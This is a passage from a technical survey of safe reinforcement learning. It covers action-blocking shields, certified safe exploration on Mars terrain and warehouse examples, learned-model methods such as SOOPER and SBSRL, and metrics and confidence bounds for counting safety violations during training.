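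Zhang and colleagues tested the safety of finished policies for three-agent teams on seven tasks, with three training runs per task and 32 starting positions per run. With the same settings throughout, nearly 100% of DGPPO's agents stayed safe for a whole episode, and DGPPO performed best among the methods that were about as safe. Teams of five and seven did similarly well on the one task where the researchers tried them. However, the safety rate is per agent, so even if 99% of agents in teams of seven stay safe, up to 7% of episodes can include a violation.

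The barrier inequality guarantees safety only if it holds in every state, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve with learning. Their analysis also leaves out randomness in the environment, such as slipping wheels. The agents were less safe with a simple hand-written margin than with the learned one.

### When blocking helps learning and when it hinders

Blocking can speed up learning when accidents end episodes early. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, show both this benefit and its opposite on one task. An agent has to cross a narrow bridge on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It slips in a random direction 4% of the time and can see hazards up to two steps away. Their filter estimates the risk of each action and adds an allowance for uncertainty:

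$$\Phi=\bar\rho+\sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}$$

Here ρ̄ is the expected risk, V is the variance of the agent's belief about it, and C is the required confidence. The filter allows an action if Φ is within the risk limit. With an expected risk of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, Φ is 0.35 at C = 0.9 and 0.15 at C = 0.5. The method lowers C as the agent revisits a state, so the filter becomes less strict with experience.

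The table gives averages over ten agents with five actions. Episodes that are neither crossings nor failures ran out of time.

| Initial belief about slipping | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Overestimates it | 0.01 | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
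| Q-learning with no filter | – | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

In all but one of the filtered settings, the agents learned a nearly optimal route within 150 to 300 episodes. Q-learning needed 300 to 1,500 episodes and succeeded in only about half its runs. Its agent fell so often at first that it rarely got far enough to find the goal.

The exception was the agent with a strict limit and no initial knowledge, which failed in 28% of episodes, compared with 11% under the looser limit. When this agent first came near a hazard, every action's estimated risk exceeded the 1% limit, so the filter fell back on whichever action looked safest. With no data to distinguish the actions, the agent chose at random. If the chosen action did no harm, it then looked safer than the untried ones, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one cell near the bridge that action was to stay put, so the agent waited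 there until it slipped off. An overly strict filter can therefore cause accidents as well as keep the agent from finding the way across.

The effect of a wrong model depends on whether it overestimates or underestimates the chance of slipping. The agent that overestimated it put the chance of a slip in any given wrong direction at 6.25%, when it was really 1%. This agent stayed one cell further from the hazard than the agent with accurate beliefs, and had far fewer failures but slightly fewer crossings. With nine actions instead of five, and the same overestimate and limit, it made only 18 crossings in 500 episodes.

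A learned shield can also favour a bad route because the agent has visited it often. On a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, Brorholt and colleagues' robust shield produced policies that were still unsafe in about 8% of episodes after training, despite the 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and repeated visits narrowed the intervals along it. This made the route look safer than less explored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it.

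Rebuilding the shield more often did not reliably help. On a task where the agent had to get around a predator, rebuilding it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final return from 5.3 to −10.7 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. On the gravity task, the same change eliminated unsafe episodes in the finished policy but lowered the return from 8.3 to −2.3.

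## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

Blocking dangerous actions works well when someone can describe the danger in advance. When nobody can, and almost no violation is acceptable, an agent can start from states or policies already known to be safe and gather evidence at their edge. It moves further out only when the evidence shows that the next step is safe. The safe set consists of the states or policies that current evidence certifies as safe.

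### Being able to return

A novice learning to fly a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again and goes higher only with practice. Until then, the pilot stays low enough to land safely by simply shutting it down. Moldovan and Abbeel turned this habit into a definition. Suppose an operator may recall the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy counts as safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with at least probability p:

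$$\Pr\bigl[\,\text{the return policy leads from } s_T \text{ to } s_0\,\bigr]\ge p$$

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state and s<sub>T</sub> is the agent's state when it is recalled. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. The return policy must also be a single plan that the agent can choose despite this uncertainty. For example, if a robot falls into a pit with two exits and does not know which one is a trap, a safe exit certainly exists, but any plan has only a 50% chance of finding it.

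Moldovan and Abbeel apply their requirement to policies rather than individual states because risk can build up with repetition. If a robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck each time it uses a ramp, it has a 90% chance of getting home after one trip and a 35% chance after ten. Listing the safe states and forbidding the rest fails here because the ramp's safety depends on how often the robot uses it.

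They proved that deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so exact answers quickly become impractical as problems grow. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is fast to check. This condition rules out some safe moves, and in one small test it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

The main test used a simulated rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so many moves were one-way. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

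| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the most cautious one. Lowering the safety requirement from 98% to 70% more than quadrupled what the rover learned, but few operators would accept a 30% risk of losing it. The rover could not explore at all under a requirement of 100%.

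### Certifying a cell before visiting it

Moldovan and Abbeel's model treated the height of each square as independent of its neighbours' heights. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) used the similarity between neighbours to judge places the agent had not visited. Their method, SafeMDP, gives every state a safety value that must not fall below a threshold h, and predicts these values with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses a set of measurements to predict a value, with an error margin, for every place. It assumes that nearby places have similar values, so the margin is narrow close to a measurement and widens with distance.

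For each state s, the model gives a prediction μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). SafeMDP relies on the lower end of the resulting confidence interval:

$$\ell(s)=\mu(s)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$$

A larger β makes the interval wider and the agent more cautious. The method also assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. It certifies a new state s if some state s′ in the safe set satisfies

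$$\ell(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h,$$

where d(s, s′) is the distance between them.

For example, suppose that in a row of cells the safety value changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next, and a cell is safe if its value is at least 2. We assume for now that measurements are exact.

| Cell measured | Value | Worst case in the next cells | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
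| 3 | 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | none |

The agent stops at cell 5. Cell 6 could have a value as high as 3.5 and lead to a large safe area, but the agent will never find out. A measurement that exceeds the threshold by m certifies cells up to a distance of m/L, so the agent progresses most slowly where the margin is small, which in a warehouse is at the doorway.

Noise slows the agent further. If the reading of 5 has an error margin of 0.5, the agent can certify only two cells from it until repeated readings narrow the margin. Smaller cells help because, if they are half as long, the value changes by at most 0.5 per cell, and the agent can certify one more cell from the reading of 2.5.

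The agent may enter a cell only if the cell has a high safety value, the agent can reach it in one move from the safe set, and the agent can get back to that set through certified cells. If cell 4 lies at the foot of a ledge that the robot can roll down but not climb, it fails the return test however high its safety value.

SafeMDP takes measurements where they could enlarge the safe set. For each certified state, it checks whether the most favourable plausible reading there would certify a new state. It then sends the agent by the shortest safe path to the passing state with the widest confidence interval. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, in a finite number of measurements. The proof assumes a safe starting area, known and deterministic moves, and a known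 limit on how fast the safety value can change between states.

Their rover explored 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain beside a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could not leave. In 525 iterations it covered over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe move. Without the return test, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it sampled the most uncertain safe moves, whether or not they would enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

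### Saving computation

The standard calculation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. This is a serious limit for a rover with a small onboard computer. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ. Their method, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running totals for each cell, so adding a reading takes the same time regardless of how many came before. It keeps the tests for reaching and returning, and still needs a safe starting area, known moves and a known L. Given these, it guarantees with high probability that the agent stays safe and ends with a near-optimal policy.

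Its error margin is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate. With the settings for its test grid of 400 cells (L = 0.08, λ = 1), the margin is about 0.14 after ten readings and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. Certifying a neighbouring cell as safe requires a further 0.08, so the agent cannot expand from a cell whose estimated value is less than 0.16 above the threshold, however many readings it takes there.

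On Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP explored with 0.79 seconds of computing and no violations, while an older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and caused one violation. But CoLSafe-MDP needs more iterations, and on a real rover each iteration may be a drive across difficult ground. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states, against 674 for the older method, which stopped expanding early by design. The count of 1,979 must be wrong or refer to a different map, because their 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe.

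### Certifying policies with a learned model

A robot with a camera or many joints has too many states to certify one by one, so methods for larger problems certify whole policies. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and keeps track of the set 𝓕<sub>n</sub> of all models that still fit the data after n episodes. A policy π belongs to the safe set if its expected cost J<sub>c</sub> meets the limit under the worst of them:

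$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

As data accumulates, the set of plausible models shrinks, so the worst case improves and more policies qualify as safe. Each episode begins with a reset, so the agent does not need a route back, though a person may have to return a real robot to its starting position.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) divides training into two phases. The designer supplies at least one safe policy and assumes that the dynamics are smooth. In the first phase, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores its task. It follows whichever certified policy leads through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain, because data from there enlarges the safe set most. In the second phase, it maximises reward within the enlarged set.

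They proved that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode meets the limit and the final policy is close to the best one the agent could safely reach. Their bound on the length of the first phase grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of steps per episode, so doubling the steps raises it at least 64-fold. The bound shows that the phase ends, but it doesn't help in planning how long to run it.

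ActSafe, using a Gaussian process as its model, explored two simple control tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with only the average model did incur safety costs. Because ActSafe was more cautious, it ended with a lower reward than the less careful versions.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process in ActSafe with a group of neural networks. Untrained networks can't be used to certify that behaviour is safe, so they first collected data for 200,000 steps (about 200 episodes at Safety Gym's usual length) without penalising safety violations. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the comparison methods and earned slightly less reward than one of them. When rewards were rare, it learned far more than a version that pursued reward from the start.

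### Learning the task while expanding

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object to expanding the set of behaviour known to be safe before learning the task. They argue that the agent wastes computation and trials learning a policy unrelated to its task, and that the theory covers only the final policy, so performance during learning can be arbitrarily poor.

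Their method, SOOPER, does both at once. The designer supplies a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that meets the limit under every plausible model. A new policy controls the robot as long as

$$C_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

C<sub><t</sub> is the discounted cost incurred so far. Q̄<sub>c</sub> is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. When the sum reaches the limit, the prior policy takes over.

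Suppose the limit is 0.1, the robot has incurred no cost, and discounting is negligible. In an open aisle the estimate is 0.02, so the new policy continues. At the doorway the proposed action raises it to 0.12, so the prior policy takes over. The previous action had passed the check, so handing over control still fits within the limit. If later data lowers the estimate at the doorway to 0.07, the new policy can try the crossing.

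Safety critics and backup policies can also hand over control in this way. SOOPER adds a way to make the handovers rarer. It trains the new policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends at the point of handover, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handovers wherever it can safely earn more. It maximises a single objective:

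$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}\Bigl(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here r̃ is the reward, including the final reward at a handover, and σ<sub>n</sub> is the model's uncertainty. The exploration bonus encourages actions that may earn more than expected. The expansion bonus encourages the agent to collect data even where the predicted reward is low, because that data may help certify better policies. Both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so in practice the agent trains with one combined bonus.

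Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the limit in every episode and that its total regret over N episodes grows roughly as

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where Γ measures how much information the agent could still gain about the dynamics. This is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N<sup>1/7</sup>. The bound is therefore useful for smooth dynamics and may be empty for irregular ones.

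In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used a prior policy trained under dynamics that differed from the true ones. It kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five, and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. SOOPER was also used to train a remote-controlled race car on a real track, where the car made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit.

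### Checking many possible models

SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model. Vignola, Lee and colleagues argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such methods are often too cautious and that their exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL, draws a finite number of possible models and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in every one. The designer must supply a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe by some margin under every model within that bound.

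The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. Suppose a random model has a 5% chance of being close enough in any one state variable, independently of the others. To be 95% sure of including a good model, the designer needs about 1,200 samples for two variables and 480,000 for four. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

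SBSRL also turns exploration into a constraint. The agent maximises reward, but its route must pass through a minimum amount of model uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this requirement, the agent does no extra exploration. When no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and exploration ends.

With high probability, every episode's policy is safe, and the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. There may be a better policy that no such series can reach, like the area behind cell 6 in the row.

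With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on the pendulum and cart tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. On the pendulum task, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. A version with neural networks controlled a real race car in three runs after training on recorded drives from the car. The reward improved and the car stayed within its cost limit, while checking only the average estimate led to higher costs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a light touch against a tyre counted for much less than a crash.

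### Staying inside the limit without a model

An agent can also expand from a safe policy without learning a model. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analysed policy updates that maximise

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\,\ln\bigl(d-J_c(\pi)\bigr).$$

The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit, which pushes the policy back. The algorithm also takes shorter steps near the limit so that updates don't overshoot it. If it starts from a known safe policy, it stays within the limit throughout learning with high probability. The number of samples per update grows with the inverse fourth power of the remaining margin, so each update needs 16 times as much data when the margin halves. The algorithm's sample bound for coming within ε of the best return is about 1/ε² times that of a method whose violations only average out to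 zero. In a small grid world, two older methods also stayed safe, but only after researchers had tuned their step sizes by hand.

### When the other agents are learning too

A robot exploring alongside others faces danger both from the terrain, which does not change when an agent measures it, and from the other robots, which change their behaviour as they learn. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) treats these dangers separately. Each agent uses a Gaussian process to judge which places are safe for it alone, and predicts the other agents' actions to avoid dangerous combinations, such as two rovers in the same spot. The agents need no central controller and do not communicate, but each must observe the positions and actions of all the others.

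The agent predicts the other agents' moves by assuming that each follows a mixture of two common exploration rules. One favours actions that might turn out well, and the other favours actions that currently look good, with some randomness. The agent estimates the mixture from the moves it has observed, then computes an upper bound on the probability of each possible next move. It considers an action only if the action passes the individual tests for safety and return and has at least an estimated 70% chance of avoiding a dangerous combination. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk of such a combination.

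In simulation, Zhu and colleagues placed one such rover among 19 learning rovers that made no attempt to avoid collisions. It was much safer than a version of SafeMDP that ignored the other rovers, and visited only slightly fewer new places. In a second test, two quadcopters had to carry an item without drifting too far apart. The pair stayed safe for longer and earned more reward when one of them used this method than when it used a learner that was penalised for unsafe states.

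A 70% threshold permits an estimated risk of 30% at a single step. The true risk should be lower because the estimate is pessimistic, but the threshold is still far from the near-certainty of safety that SafeMDP aims for. The method also checks only one step ahead, so it can miss a collision that has already become unavoidable, and it assumes that all agents have the same reward function.

Other agents that are still learning undermine safety certificates in a more basic way. SafeMDP keeps the narrowest interval consistent with all its past measurements, so its safe set never shrinks. This works for fixed hazards such as rocks, but not for robots whose behaviour changes. Suppose robot A crosses the doorway 300 times without a collision while B waits, which shows with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 1% per crossing. If B then learns to go first, the doorway stays certified even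 though those crossings are evidence about a policy that B no longer follows.

Another robot's movement alone also weakens a certificate. Suppose the safety value is the distance between two robots, A and B, which must be at least 2. If only A moves, one cell per step, a distance of 5 certifies three steps. If B may also be moving towards A at that speed, the distance can fall by 2 per step, and a distance of 5 certifies only one step. The contracts described earlier avoid both problems by fixing what each robot may do. Without them, the designer has to assume B will take the most dangerous actions it can, or withdraw the certificate whenever B's policy changes.

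### How much the guarantee depends on its assumptions

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantee holds only if the prior knowledge and the smoothness assumption are correct. If the safety value in the row can actually fall by 2 per cell, cell 3 could be at −1 despite a reading of 5 in cell 0. The agent has certified cell 3 and will enter it without warning. A more cautious assumption restricts the agent severely. With L = 2, the same reading certifies only one cell, and with L above 3 it certifies none. The agent cannot reliably estimate L from its own data, because values often change fastest at the edge of a hazard, where it has taken no measurements.

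The SafeMDP experiments did not use the settings that its proof requires. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula makes β about 8,000 at the first measurement, even with its information term set to 1. The interval would extend about 90 standard deviations to either side, so the rover would hardly move. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is correct, any given state's true value then has about an 8% chance of falling below the interval. They also tuned the model's assumptions about the terrain to get both safety and good coverage. The rover's clean record therefore supports the tuned method but does not test the theorem.

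Murali and colleagues used the same L for Mars as for their randomly generated grid. With L at 0.08 per cell, a slope would need at least seven cells to steepen from level ground to the 29-degree limit, but a crater rim could easily steepen faster. All four Mars experiments in this section appear to use terrain from the same area, near 31° south and 202° east, so they provide little evidence about other landscapes.

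With learned models, the weakest point is often the starting policy. SOOPER's guarantee requires a prior policy that is safe on the real system, but a simulator that leaves out a delay or a slippery patch may produce an unsafe one. The robot would then rely on an unsafe policy at the most dangerous moments. The versions with neural networks also lack the proven error margins of Gaussian processes. The hardware tests of SOOPER and SBSRL used a small race car avoiding tyres, which is limited evidence for other kinds of robot.

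Despite these weaknesses, an agent needs some assumptions, because without any it could never justify leaving the region it knows. The error margins are also useful when the proofs do not strictly apply. In the tests of both ActSafe and SBSRL, the versions that ignored uncertainty incurred costs that the full methods avoided.

The objection is more serious for some safety values than for others. A robot's distance to the nearest shelf changes by at most one cell when it moves one cell, so L is known from geometry. But the floor's grip can change abruptly at a patch of oil, and no number of readings on the dry floor would reveal the change.

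## Measuring a training run and recognising when it goes wrong

Because every safety guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail on a real floor, the operator also has to measure what happens during training. A useful record contains:

1. the total number of violations during training, including those caused by exploratory actions
2. the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps
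3. the number of violations before the agents first reach a target return
4. the same counts for each group of states, with the number of visits to each group
5. the final policy's violations in separate test episodes.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the cost rate in their 2019 paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but it makes slow learners look safer than they are. Suppose method A causes 2 collisions per 1,000 steps and reaches the target return after 100,000 steps, while method B causes 1 per 1,000 and needs 500,000 steps. B has half the cost rate but causes 500 collisions before reaching the target, compared with 200 for A. Leaving out runs that never reach the target would make an unreliable method look safe, so the operator should report how many there were and how many violations they caused.

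*CRAX* measures safety during training by the average amount above the limit:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\{\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\}\,dt$$

Ĉ(t) is the average cost per episode in tests after t training steps, and training runs from T<sub>0</sub> to T<sub>1</sub>. A score of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. On a task with a speed limit for a simulated humanoid, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training, although all four met it at the end. FOCOPS, the method that did not exceed it, barely learned the task.

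This score does not count costs below the limit. CRAX uses a limit of 25 and trains for 500 million steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, agents could take 12.5 million unsafe steps and still score zero. The result also depends on which part of training is measured. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs above the limit, but only after the first 30% of training, so its figure leaves out the agents' earliest mistakes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of all training episodes that exceeded the limit and the average excess in those episodes.

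When risk is uneven, the counts for each group of states matter most. The operator should define the groups before training, for example by position, speed and distance to the nearest robot. Groups based on a safety critic's estimates would hide the critic's mistakes, because a dangerous state that it rates as safe would end up in the safe group. The counts also need the number of visits, as these invented figures show:

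| | First 1,000 shifts | Last 1,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway crossings | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions at the doorway | 100 | 10 |
| Collisions per 100 crossings | 1 | 1 |

Collisions fell by 90%, but each crossing is as dangerous as before. The robots just cross less often.

A final policy's mean cost can hide very unsafe episodes, so its worst episodes also need to be measured. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, CPO's mean cost was 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten seeds per method and 1,000 test episodes per seed. It reports the overall share of safe episodes, the lowest safety rate of any seed and the largest single violation.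 It also used ten separate episodes to choose which checkpoint to test. Choosing the checkpoint with the best final test results would make a lucky policy look safe.

### Long stretches and brief touches

In many simulated tasks, an agent incurs a cost at every step it spends in a hazard. A total of 30 could therefore mean 30 brief touches or one long stay. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) introduced a metric that separates the two, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averages these lengths over episodes:

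$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[\text{longest run of consecutive steps with a cost in episode }\tau\bigr]$$

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an episode-level violation rate, which is the share of 100 test episodes with at least one violation. An episode with many violations therefore counts the same as an episode with one. The table compares the metrics on three invented patterns of violations, each with a total of 30 unsafe steps in ten 400-step episodes.

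| Pattern | Cost rate | Episodes with a violation | EMCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate unsafe steps in every episode | 0.75% | 100% | 1 |
| One three-step stretch in every episode | 0.75% | 100% | 3 |
| One 30-step stretch in a single episode | 0.75% | 10% | 3 |

The episode-level rate makes the last pattern look safest, although it contains by far the longest stay in a hazard. EMCC separates the brief touches in the first row from the other two patterns, but it gives those two the same score because it averages over episodes. Reporting the longest stay in a hazard across the whole run would distinguish them.

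*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* reports EMCC for each third of training, which shows when the long stretches of violations happened. It also finds that an agent can have a low EMCC after settling on an unsafe policy. An agent that breaks the constraint often but briefly would have a low EMCC, so EMCC cannot replace the total count of violations.

The right metric depends on how the harm arises. The episode-level rate suits harm from a single event, such as a collision that wrecks a robot, while EMCC suits harm that builds up during exposure, such as a motor overheating. When every episode ends at its first unsafe step, no unsafe stretch can be longer than one step, so the two metrics are equal.

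### Comparing methods at several safety settings

A method's safety limit or starting multiplier determines how cautious it is, so a comparison at one setting can reflect the setting more than the method's quality. On PointGoal1, Mani and colleagues also tested SauteRL, which gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input. SauteRL was safer than CPO, with a cost of 1.08 per 100 training steps against 1.61, but its return was lower, at 3.63 against 6.25. These figures don't show which method would earn the higher return at the same cost.

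This problem remains even when both methods have the same limit. In CRAX's tests on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, an off-policy Lagrangian method ended with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 under a limit of 25, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowance and earned more reward.

Training each method at several settings and plotting total violations during training against final return gives a fairer comparison. Mani and colleagues did this for the pen task and a simulated four-legged robot, varying CPO's limit and another method's starting multiplier. CPO achieved a better balance between violations and return with the steps-to-cost model than without it. The invented figures below show what such a plot can reveal.

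| Setting | Method A: violations | Method A: return | Method B: violations | Method B: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 150 | 60 |
| Medium | 300 | 65 | 400 | 75 |
| Loose | 900 | 85 | 1,000 | 80 |

At the medium setting, A causes fewer violations and B earns more, so neither is clearly better. If we join each method's points with straight lines, the lines cross once, at about 670 violations. An operator who can accept 150 violations should choose B, which earns 60 compared with about 46 for A, while one who can accept 900 should choose A. The plot should also mark any setting whose final policy breaks the limit, since a high return from such a policy is not useful.

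Testing a range of settings can also show that none is acceptable. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 17 policies on PointGoal1, most of them trained with stronger or tail-based constraints. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, returns fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. None of the 17 policies brought that average within the limit of 25. The horizontal axis shows cost after training, so the plot does not show how much damage each setting caused during training.

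Each point needs several training runs. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it only slowly. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty. Ordinary learning settings need equal care. On Point Push, limiting each policy update more tightly raised three methods' rewards from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Without that adjustment, a reader could have attributed FOCOPS's lead to how it handles safety.

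### Confidence bounds for rarely visited states

Suppose the finished policy completes n independent test episodes without a violation. The 95% upper bound on its risk is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.3% per episode. But if only 20 of those episodes included a passage through the doorway, the bound is about 14% per passage.

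Both bounds are correct. If 2% of episodes include a doorway passage, a risk of 14% per passage adds only 0.28% to the risk per episode, so nearly all the risk the overall bound allows could be at the doorway. If the operator later changes the layout so that every shift includes a passage, the risk per shift could be as high as 14%, and the 0.3% bound would no longer apply.

Smaller tests provide almost no information about such places. In 100 episodes, the number used in the tests by Tetteh and Fleming and by Wang and colleagues, the robots would pass through this doorway twice on average, with a 13% chance of never passing through it.

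| Clean passages | 95% upper bound per passage | Ordinary episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 100 |
| 20 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50,000 |

The operator can avoid most of this work by sampling risky states on purpose. If each test starts just before the doorway, 299 short tests replace 15,000 full episodes. The results need their own line in the report, because adding them to the ordinary episodes would give the doorway far more weight than it has in normal use. To estimate the overall risk, the operator weights each group by how often it occurs:

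$$p_{\text{episode}}\approx\sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

Here p<sub>g</sub> is the risk per passage through group g and w<sub>g</sub> is the average number of passages per episode. The formula works when the risks are small. Three collisions in 300 doorway tests give an estimated risk of 1% per passage, which adds 0.02% per episode at current traffic levels. If doorway traffic increases, the operator can update w<sub>g</sub> without repeating the tests, provided the robots still meet under similar conditions.

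The test must start from realistic states. A robot at rest in front of the doorway faces an easier task than one that arrives at speed with a load, so the operator should restart a simulator from states saved during ordinary episodes. The policies must also stay fixed during the test. Clean passages from training don't give a valid bound for the final policy, because earlier policies produced them.

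Testing more groups raises the chance that at least one group's risk bound is too low. If the operator calculates separate 95% bounds for ten independent groups, that chance can reach 40%. Using 99.5% bounds lowers it to about 5%, but the operator then needs 528 clean passages instead of 299 to show that a group's risk is below 1%.

### Symptoms and first checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | First checks |
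|---|---|---|
| Agents stand still | The penalty or filter is too strict, or early accidents made every state look dangerous | Count episodes that are both safe and successful; loosen the limit in a simulator |
| The multiplier swings | It reacts too late or too strongly, or each cost estimate uses too few episodes | Plot cost and multiplier together; use larger batches, then a smaller step size |
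| Blocking does not become rarer | The agent learns from the wrong action, the filter blocks harmless actions, or exploration keeps proposing dangerous ones | Log proposed and executed actions; count blocks per visit; repeat with exploration off |
| Violations fall only because agents stopped visiting an area | The agents learned to avoid the area instead of how to act there | Compare violations per visit; start test episodes in the area |
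| Violations return when a partner's policy changes or an agent is added | The agents' habits suit only their old partners, or there are more ways to collide | Restore the old partner or team size; test other saved partners |

Agents that stand still are easy to miss because their safety figures look good. On PointPush1, where the agent has to push a box to a goal, Tetteh and Fleming's SAC-Lagrangian agents had a mean cost of 8, well within the limit, and a return of zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) offers a simple check, which is to count the training episodes that reach the goal and, separately, those that reach it without violating any constraint. If violations fall but the second count stops rising, the agents have stopped doing the task safely and may have stopped doing it at all. The agent on the island that moved back and forth near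 its start would fail this check.

The multiplier may swing because it responds late or because of sampling noise. If the policy averages a steady 0.1 collisions per shift and each batch has 20 shifts, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the multiplier will rise and fall even if the policy never changes. Larger batches reduce the swings caused by noise, but not those caused by the delay. CSPO's "time to safety", the number of epochs a run takes to get back within the limit after exceeding it, shows whether a change to the update rule has helped.

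The number of blocked actions need not fall to zero. The robot that acts at random 10% of the time will still try to enter an occupied doorway in 2% of meetings, however well it has learned to wait. Only a rate that stays well above 2% suggests a problem with the policy or the filter. Running the policy in a simulator without the filter then shows whether the robot has learned to wait or depends on the filter to stop it.

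Violations can also come from underestimated costs. The operator can detect this by comparing predicted and actual cost for each group of states. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* suggests addressing it by replaying costly experiences more often.

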